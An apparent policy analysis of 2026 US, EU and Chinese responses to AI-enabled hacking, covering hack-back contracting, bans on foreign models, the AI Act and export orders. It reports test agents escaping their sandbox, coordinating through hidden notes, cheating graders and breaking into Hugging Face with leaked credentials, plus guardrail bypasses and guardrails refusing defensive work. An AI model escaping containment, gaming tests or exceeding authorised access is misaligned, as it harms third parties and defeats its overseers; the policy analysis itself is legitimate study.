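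The United States and China agreed on new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Before the September round, American officials wanted to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks (Reuters 2026, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*). They also suggested that American and Chinese AI companies should "police themselves" and share information (The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*).

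Xi's state visit to Washington later that month had a more modest result. The governments announced a regular dialogue, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when a model from its own country causes serious trouble. In mid-November the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

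Just Security argues that both countries should want to stop criminals from using their companies' models for attacks at home. China might agree because of cases like the operator in Zhuhai, whose autonomous attacks targeted systems inside China. A channel would be most useful against such criminals. In a state-sponsored case, the warning would go to the government that ordered the attack. It could still serve a legal purpose, because a message with an account name and a server address is a demand to stop, and China could not later claim ignorance. But the channel may cover only models that escape their developers' control, not people who misuse models.

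### Hacking the hackers

Counter-hacking means breaking into an attacker's systems to gather information or stop an operation. With open-weight models, it can be the only way to see the attacker's prompts without help from the attacker's home government. It is much less useful for taking the model away, because an attacker who loses a copy of DeepSeek can download it again in an afternoon.

American investigators collected evidence from computers abroad long before AI agents existed. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. An American judge admitted the evidence, and one of the men, Vasiliy Gorshkov, went to prison. Russia's security service responded by opening a criminal case against an FBI agent involved.

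Military hackers have also attacked criminal infrastructure. In 2020 US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, attacked TrickBot, a network of infected computers that criminals could rent, around the same time that a technology company obtained a court order against it. The law firm Steptoe credits the effort with removing 94% of TrickBot's servers, but TrickBot's operators were sending out new malware within months.

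The main constraint on counter-hacking has been a shortage of staff. In 2026 Qilin, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, claimed to have broken into the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, and briefly published 6.3 gigabytes of what it said were the bureau's files. Uren thinks retaliation by the FBI or Cyber Command would have been inconceivable until recently, because both had more pressing work.

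### The August 2026 memorandum

On 12 August 2026 Donald Trump signed a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), that tries to supply the missing staff from private companies. It sets up a programme under the National Coordination Center, a federal law enforcement body, with one director from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. Only American companies can join. They must pass vetting and sign a contract with one of the two departments, which may require a bond of at least $1 million that the company forfeits if it breaks the contract.

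A participating company can carry out two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, it breaks into a system and collects information while trying to stay hidden. In an effects operation, it disrupts, alters or destroys systems or data. The directors must review each proposed operation and approve it in writing. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law.

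Victims cannot hack back themselves under the programme. A bank, for example, can make a commercial agreement with a participating company and share what it knows, and the company can use the information to propose an operation. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, expect most participants to be defence contractors and small firms that specialise in offensive hacking.

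The permitted targets are foreign groups that commit cybercrime against the American government, persons or interests. A group is excluded if it is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated under a foreign government's direction". Officials are to assume it is neither unless "clear intelligence" connects it to a government.

Experts read this definition differently. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* describes groups associated with a state as forbidden targets. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* concludes that criminals with state support can qualify, and the word "wholly" supports that reading. QTFY had customers besides Chinese intelligence, so it could be a target based on the wording alone, though a classified annex may rule such groups out.

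The definition is also looser than the ILC's test. A contractor that carries out some intrusions on a ministry's orders and others for its own profit is not "wholly" directed by the ministry, yet the intrusions the ministry ordered are acts of the state. An American company could therefore attack a group as ordinary criminals while the group was, under international law, acting for a government.

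Officials could target the attacker of the South Korean banks only if they found an American victim or interpreted American interests broadly. Storm-0940 attacked customers of an American company, but Microsoft regards it as aligned with the Chinese state, so whether officials could target it would depend on how clear the intelligence was.

### Would private hackers be faster?

The main arguments for the programme are speed and capacity. CSIS cites an estimate that the United States loses more than $20 billion a year to cybercrime, and argues that large companies have intelligence capabilities close to those of a state. Companies have had to get court permission to disrupt criminals' systems, as Google did in January 2026 before taking down a network that hid hackers' locations. Steptoe doubts that courts can approve effective operations quickly enough.

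The new process also causes delays, because officials have to check before each operation that it will not interfere with other agencies' work. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology thinks the process can be fast or coordinated in this way, but not both. In the institute's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), he worries about a company "blowing up" a Justice Department investigation just before an indictment. CSIS adds that working out a group's ties to a state can take months.

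CSIS proposes that the government draw up a list of approved targets and share the intelligence with the companies in advance. That seems sensible for an established group like Qilin, but it would not help with a new attacker like the one in South Korea, who hit seven firms in five days. CSIS also recommends starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency. That is probably the best place to start because a wallet rarely belongs to a bystander.

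It is also uncertain how many companies will want to join. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official, pointed out that the memorandum creates no new legal powers. It relies on the CFAA's exemption for authorised government work, and nobody has tested whether that covers a private firm. Bailey thinks participants would be "buying a lot of risk without much protection". *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in mid-October the administration was still filling the programme's leadership posts and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies.

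No American promise can protect a company's staff from foreign law. An American contractor who had broken into foreign computers could be arrested while travelling abroad, as Xu Zewei was by Italian police in Milan.

### Hitting the wrong computer

Hackers often work through other people's machines. A company that attacked the apparent source of QTFY's traffic, for example, might have disabled a family's router. Steptoe warns that foreign businesses whose systems hackers have taken over could be harmed again by a counterattack and have no way to recover their losses.

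Artex would be a difficult target for the same reason. Some of the 8,427 exposed consoles belong to lawful testers. If, hypothetically, one in ten did, an operation against every console would hit more than 800 innocent users, many of them in countries that had not consented to it.

The memorandum requires a company that mistakenly exceeds its approved limits to stop, minimise the intrusion and tell the government, which then informs the Justice Department. Its examples all involve American people or systems in the United States or under American control. Foreign bystanders depend on a general promise to respect the country's international obligations, and on procedures that the two departments had to write by 11 October.

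Supporters can reply that criminals do far more damage to bystanders than a supervised operation would, and that written approval gives officials a chance to catch errors. This is fair if the officials have good evidence, but Jason Kikta of the security company Automox called it "farcical" to expect private companies to identify attackers better than the NSA. The presumption about state links makes the problem worse, because an agency that put the chance of a state link at 86%, as in the earlier calculation, might still decide that it lacked "clear intelligence".

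International law gives the United States another reason to be careful. Participating companies act on the government's instructions and under its control, so their operations are almost certainly attributable to the United States under the same ILC article that makes China responsible for a contractor acting on a ministry's orders. If one of these companies wrecks a server in Germany, Germany can complain to the US government.

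### Escalation

A state may retaliate if hackers it favours are attacked. DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program*, says it is hard to separate criminals from the government in Russia. Steptoe thinks that a company that attacked a state-linked group could become a target of state hackers, and that Russia and others might respond with more aggressive attacks on American infrastructure. Such attacks would also harm companies that had never joined the programme.

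The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness catalogued cyber conflicts between rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found that they seldom escalated much. The operation against TrickBot also led to no known Russian retaliation against the United States. But these operations were fairly rare and mostly under the direct command of governments that had thought about the consequences. A programme designed to run many more of them, through companies that may earn money from each one, could well lead to more escalation.

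AI agents add to the risk. The memorandum does not exclude them, as Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes, and companies chosen for their speed will want to use them. An agent ordered to disrupt a ransomware group could enter systems nobody had sent it to, as the OpenAI models did when they attacked Hugging Face. It might move from a criminal's rented server into a Russian ministry's network, and Moscow would have no particular reason to believe it was an accident.

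Cooper and Chertoff point out that an AI agent that ignored its limits would be acting outside government supervision, so the company could lose its domestic legal protection. The United States might still be held responsible internationally, because a state that controls an operation can be responsible even when someone ignores its instructions. Just Security proposes that companies first test agents on simulated networks, keep tamper-proof logs and be able to shut an agent down mid-operation. It also proposes that the government allow AI operations against a narrower set of targets. This limit on targets seems the most valuable of the proposals, since a shutdown switch helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

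## Restricting foreign models at home

A government has far more power over its own residents than over hackers abroad. It can forbid its officials, suppliers or citizens to use a foreign-developed model, and it can set conditions for any developer that wants these users as customers. In the United States, such rules could affect many businesses. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

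### Four kinds of ban

A device ban stops officials from using a model on government equipment. A procurement rule applies to companies that sell to the government, and it can cover the tools they use as well as what they deliver. A general prohibition applies to everyone in the country. A removal order requires a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face to take down the model's files.

| Measure | United States | South Korea | European Union |
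|---|---|---|---|
| Device ban | In force for defence and intelligence agencies under the 2026 defence act | Several ministries blocked DeepSeek in February 2025 under their own security rules | Up to member states; Czechia banned DeepSeek from its public administration in July 2025 |
| Procurement rule | In force for defence and intelligence contracts under the same act | General security vetting of IT products for public bodies | Public buyers can set security conditions; no EU-wide exclusion of Chinese models |
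| General prohibition | None; the Commerce Department has powers it could use | None; the privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app for about ten weeks in 2025 | None; Italy restricted DeepSeek's service in January 2025 under data protection law |
| Removal from hosting sites | No general power; depends on court orders, copyright claims or a site's own rules | A regulator can have illegal content blocked, including malicious programs | Sites must deal with notices of illegal content under the Digital Services Act |

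One part of the American device ban sets rules for the Defense Department (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*), and the other bans DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*). Civilian agencies mostly fall outside both. In September, Reuters found that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

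The procurement rule bars companies from using "covered AI" to carry out defence or intelligence contracts. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) says the rule mainly targets DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer, but also covers developers based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. AGORA's summary puts those other developers in a separate category, so the rule for them may be looser. Freshfields expects that contractors will have to certify their compliance, and the government can sue a contractor that certifies falsely.

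The obvious tool for a general prohibition is Executive Order 13873, which Donald Trump signed in 2019. It lets the Commerce Department ban transactions in information technology from companies controlled by, or under the jurisdiction of, a foreign adversary such as China if the technology poses an unacceptable risk. In June 2024 Commerce used this power to ban sales of the Russian antivirus program Kaspersky and to stop its updates. A similar order would have much less effect on an open-weight model, because downloaded weights keep working without updates, while antivirus software soon loses its value without them.

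The Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The White House also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who opposed heavy regulation stopped both plans. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea of a ban, but by November the administration was considering a milder rule that would make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The administration's separate framework for testing powerful models before release says it does not restrict open models afterwards, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

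Removal from hosting sites is the least developed of the four measures. American law protects sites from most liability for what their users upload, and GitHub's rules allow security tools unless someone is using them in an active attack. European regulators have acted against DeepSeek's app. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported it to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide what to do. Neither that report nor the Italian and South Korean measures removed DeepSeek's weights from hosting sites.

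### Would a ban reduce hacking?

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, calls the breaches of South Korean banks "an early warning" about Chinese models. A ban on these models would not be a sensible response, because hackers could ignore it, the government could not withdraw the copies already in circulation, and defenders would lose at least as much from it as attackers.

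A domestic ban on foreign models would not apply to most of the hackers. The only suspect in the bank attacks may live in Guangdong, where a South Korean law against using DeepSeek would have no force. Attackers can also use a Chinese model against a bank that does not use one. A ban would apply to criminals at home, but they already risk years in prison for hacking. If 10 of every 100 people attacking American hospitals lived in the United States, and a ban persuaded half of them to give up Chinese models, it would affect five attackers, who could switch to something else. Nearly every hospital, meanwhile, would comply with the ban.

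Withdrawing copies is also unrealistic. The House committees point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. The committees compare Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment that Congress spent $5 billion to "rip and replace", but that equipment is physical and inspectors can find it. Tom's Hardware concluded that downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible, and Artex has shown how quickly copies spread after a developer withdraws the original.

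The best evidence of how restrictions would affect defenders comes from an intrusion in which the attacking models were American and the victim relied on a Chinese one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must attack a piece of software to obtain a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards its products have. The test computers were supposed to have no internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal store called Artifactory, which was connected to the internet.

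OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the store. By 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed part of this activity. According to the company's technical report, a monitoring alert led staff to the hacking test on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that it did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline, found that someone had gained administrator control of it, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July.

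The next day the agents found another way to the internet and set up a new message board. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, might have the answers to their tasks. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online and shared them with the others. Over the next three days, agents used the credentials and several unknown software flaws to break into the company. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

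No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of 198 tasks in the 898-task set, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores. In its recorded reasoning, one agent described using a leaked credential against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", then returned to the goal of solving the task.

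Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company had reported the attack to the police and could not tell which model was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events a day later, told Hugging Face and publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July. Without OpenAI's logs and its willingness to come forward, the police might have spent months looking for a human hacker.

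ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried hosted models for its investigation, including Anthropic's Fable 5, but their guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and finished in hours a job that it says would normally take days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own hardware, the stolen credentials never left its systems.

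An American ban on GLM 5.2 would have deprived Hugging Face of its best available tool during an emergency without hindering OpenAI's agents. The loose guardrails that attract hackers also made the Chinese model useful for defence, because incident responders may have to send requests that look as malicious as a hacker's. In one evaluation reported in TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a technique for getting past guardrails, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

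However, the incident does not prove that defenders need Chinese models. Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI publish American open-weight models, and one of these might have worked if it was capable enough. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models. Defenders who had such access before an attack would lose less from a ban. But the House committees find that the United States currently has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on price and performance. Uren argues against an outright ban for similar reasons.

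### What bans can achieve

Banning a foreign app can protect the data people type into it. DeepSeek's app sends users' prompts to servers in China, where the authorities can demand them. In early 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had also passed prompts to another Chinese company without users' consent. The regulator suspended new downloads, DeepSeek stopped the transfers and changed its privacy policy, and the app returned in April. The suspension worked because DeepSeek wanted South Korean users, but the attacker who used its model against South Korean banks in 2026 did not need the app.

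The concern about data reaching the developer does not apply to weights that a company runs on its own servers. Airbnb says it uses Chinese models only through American providers, which keeps its customers' data away from the developer. A government worried about data could therefore ban the developer's hosted service and still allow the weights.

A model's weights may also carry a risk of insecure code. CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that one DeepSeek model wrote code with serious security flaws more often when the request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. In one test, the rate rose from 19% to about 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of training, but a defence contractor that uses such a model to write software could still be giving hackers extra ways in. A procurement rule that keeps such models out of weapons software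 might prevent a few intrusions, though only by making the targets safer.

Disclosure rules could also help the government and customers know which companies to warn if a serious flaw turned up in Qwen. A website notice would not reveal a renamed copy of the model inside a supplier's product unless the supplier had to disclose it too.

### The free-expression objection

Banning published weights would also stop people from sharing and studying information. In 2000, a US appeals court held that the constitution's protection of free speech covers computer source code, in a case about a professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that the post office could not require Americans to request communist propaganda from abroad in writing before delivering it. An American researcher who wants to download or repost DeepSeek's weights has free speech rights,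 although DeepSeek, as a foreign company outside the country, does not.

The government could answer, as it might under sanctions law, that weights are a tool, since hardly anyone reads billions of numbers for their message. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, so a court might accept more regulation of them.

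Even then, the government would have to show that a ban served an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025 mainly because the app collected data on 170 million Americans for a company under Chinese control. A model downloaded to an American computer collects no data for its developer, so the government would probably have to argue that a ban prevents hacking. The weakness of that argument would then be a legal problem too. A ban could also stop independent researchers from testing Chinese models for the flaws that worry officials.

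A narrower rule, such as one limited to government systems or to versions of a model deliberately adapted for hacking, would be easier to defend. European law also protects expression and requires restrictions to be proportionate, so a rule's scope would matter there too.

### Regulating the developer through its market

The EU's AI Act regulates foreign developers but does not ban their models. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the market. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but GLM-5.3 was released after August 2025, so it gets no grace period.

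The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence and loss of control among the risks to address. A developer whose model does not refuse any hacking task would have to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

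Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork only if the model has a free and open licence and poses no systemic risk. For models that do pose a systemic risk, Zhipu has the same duties as OpenAI.

The EU AI Act does little about people who remove a model's safeguards after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. For a model just over the systemic-risk threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The House committees put the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of computing, which buys roughly a thousandth of that many operations.

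A company with no European office must appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a model with systemic risk there. Even if it refuses, the AI Office can request information from it and, if the model is open-weight, download the weights and test them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with sales of €20 billion would risk €600 million. The fine would be harder to collect from a company with no assets or paying customers in Europe. When Italy's regulator questioned DeepSeek in 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

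The Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that refuses. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), says the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. He seems to underrate the formal power, but he is right that it is limited in practice, because the office depends on the developer to act and published weights would stay available elsewhere.

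A developer can also write a licence that excludes the EU, as the Chinese company Tencent has done for some models. If a European business builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat that business as the model's provider. This gives European customers some protection, but a hacker will ignore the licence.

The AI Office is also small for the job. Its enforcement unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web. Its first step was to send questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has said that the EU wants to be better able to evaluate models, particularly for cybersecurity, by 2027.

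### Does the Act cover an escaped test model?

Most enforcement tools are hard to apply to the Hugging Face break-in because no human hacker chose the target. Prosecutors have no operator with criminal intent, and no foreign state sponsored the attack. A regulator can still ask whether the developer took adequate precautions. OpenAI's own account contains much relevant evidence, including that staff had noticed agents reaching the internet in May and that the alert in June did not stop the test.

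Companies other than OpenAI have also had this problem. Anthropic has said that Claude got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident. Around the start of September, news emerged that OpenAI's models had also targeted a German website.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the office's first requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape, as well as outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that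 month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

Any case would have to deal with the Act's research exemption, which covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not set out to test anything in the real world, and it can argue that it was running an internal test and that the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype it never meant to release.

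The Commission has told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it will judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the law would need updating if the exemption covers models that break out of their tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

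The exemption fits the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less well. OpenAI was testing it alongside the prototype, and Uren described it at the time as the company's current best model. Agents running on it reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, it could hardly say that the testing came before release. But a case limited to that model would leave out most of what went wrong, which involved the prototype.

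A broad reading of the exemption would also be odd because a university researcher who uploaded a harmless model might have legal duties that OpenAI did not have while testing a far more dangerous one. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their work on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face could fall under the Act.

The Commission's better argument is probably about risk assessment. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI already has duties for the models it sells, and it meets them partly through how it tests and contains its agents. The argument is untested, and a court might find that it extends those duties to a prototype the Act doesn't cover.

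American legislators have considered a more direct power. Two days after OpenAI's admission, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The government could use this power to stop a dangerous test on an American company's servers, whether or not the model was on sale, but not to switch off a copy of GLM-5.3 in someone's home.

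## Denying foreign hackers access to models, chips and cloud computing

A country with its own AI companies can try to keep their products away from hackers abroad. The United States has the most to withhold, because American companies run the leading hosted models and design most of the advanced chips. Other governments have to accept its choices. If Washington bars foreigners from an American model, a bank in Seoul loses access to it, and so does anyone in Guangdong who wanted to use it to attack the bank.

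### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations are the main American rules for civilian products with military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. They cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Sending any of these abroad is an export, whether by ship or by email. Most exports need no licence. A company must apply for one if a control list restricts the item for that destination, or if the rules restrict the buyer or the intended use.

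An export can also happen inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China, because the colleague could take the knowledge home. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, a category that excludes permanent residents. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can barely read.

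Software and information that anyone can obtain without restriction mostly fall outside the regulations. This exemption protects free speech and scientific exchange, and requiring a licence would do little to stop foreigners from getting a program they can already download.

### The older controls on hacking tools

Export controls on hacking tools predate current AI models. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to cover products that create, deliver or command "intrusion software", as well as the technology for developing it. They left out the intrusion software itself, so a victim can send a sample to a foreign analyst.

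When BIS proposed an American version in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. The Wassenaar members added exemptions in 2017 for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. The American rule, in force since March 2022, includes them. It also lets a company send these tools to most private customers abroad without a licence, unless the company has reason to know someone will use them without the system owner's permission. Sales to the Chinese or Russian government still need a licence.

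These controls can work against a commercial seller in a member country. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, a Munich spyware company, over sales to Turkey without an export licence. The controls are much harder to apply to Artex. Its developer released it from China, which does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the controls exempt free public software anyway. They also do not cover general-purpose language models, because they apply only to products specially designed for intrusion.

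### Secret weights, hosted models and open weights

Export law is easiest to apply to secret model weights. If Anthropic emailed a private model's weights to a customer in Singapore, it would be exporting them. Letting a foreign engineer copy them in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export law.

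However, neither act necessarily needs a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration added some model weights to the control list, but the law firm King & Spalding explained that this excluded open-weight models and closed ones trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule would have covered closed weights that a foreign company trained on chips made with American technology. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A licence requirement also would not stop a hacker from stealing weights.

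Export law is harder to apply to hosted models. A user in Seoul who sends a prompt to an American model receives text but not the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says companies have widely relied on these opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use. Its supporters presumably thought existing law did not cover such use.

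The government could respond that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, since an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool would be information needed to develop a controlled item. But most answers contain no such information, so the argument justifies a ban on all foreign use only if the model's guardrails cannot block the answers that do. The government could also argue that foreigners who distill a model are slowly extracting its technology. *Harvard Law Review* doubts this, because giving a foreigner object code is not a deemed export, even though people can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

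An American developer generally needs no export licence to publish its model weights for anyone to download. DeepSeek and Zhipu publish theirs from China, so no American exporter is involved. American export law therefore applies most strongly to secret weights, which few hackers ever obtain, and barely restricts the models that the FBI found most often in attackers' copies of Artex.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

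Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strict guardrails and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

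The letter did not explain the danger. Officials had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable 5's guardrails. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, presented the government's case that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

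Anthropic's second account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Amazon or the government could easily have repeated the test. If the result is right, a hacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same help from a Chinese model the same day.

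The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce imposed the licence requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that takes effect at once. It has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown identifies two provisions in the letter. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Fear of Chinese military intelligence could explain requiring a licence for China, but it hardly explains requiring one for someone such as a lawyer in Canada.

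No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

By then the government had begun to ease the controls. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to quickly report serious ways around their guardrails.

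Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the case for the order, which is that when officials think foreigners may be gaining a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. That is reasonable when the ability is new and the pause is short. This pause was short, at 18 days, but the ability was apparently not new.

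Critics objected to the method as much as the decision. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, called it "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* and noted that the same bureau was allowing sales of powerful AI chips to China. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law. It argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied that standard to every company. Officials reportedly had no plans to do so, and the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, so some observers suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out.

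The settlement also hurt defenders. Some had already complained that Fable 5 refused routine security work, and Anthropic said the new filter would block harmless requests more often. About two weeks after the model returned, its guardrails were among those that hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The June filter may have contributed, although nobody has shown that the older one would have allowed the work.

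### Checking who the customer is

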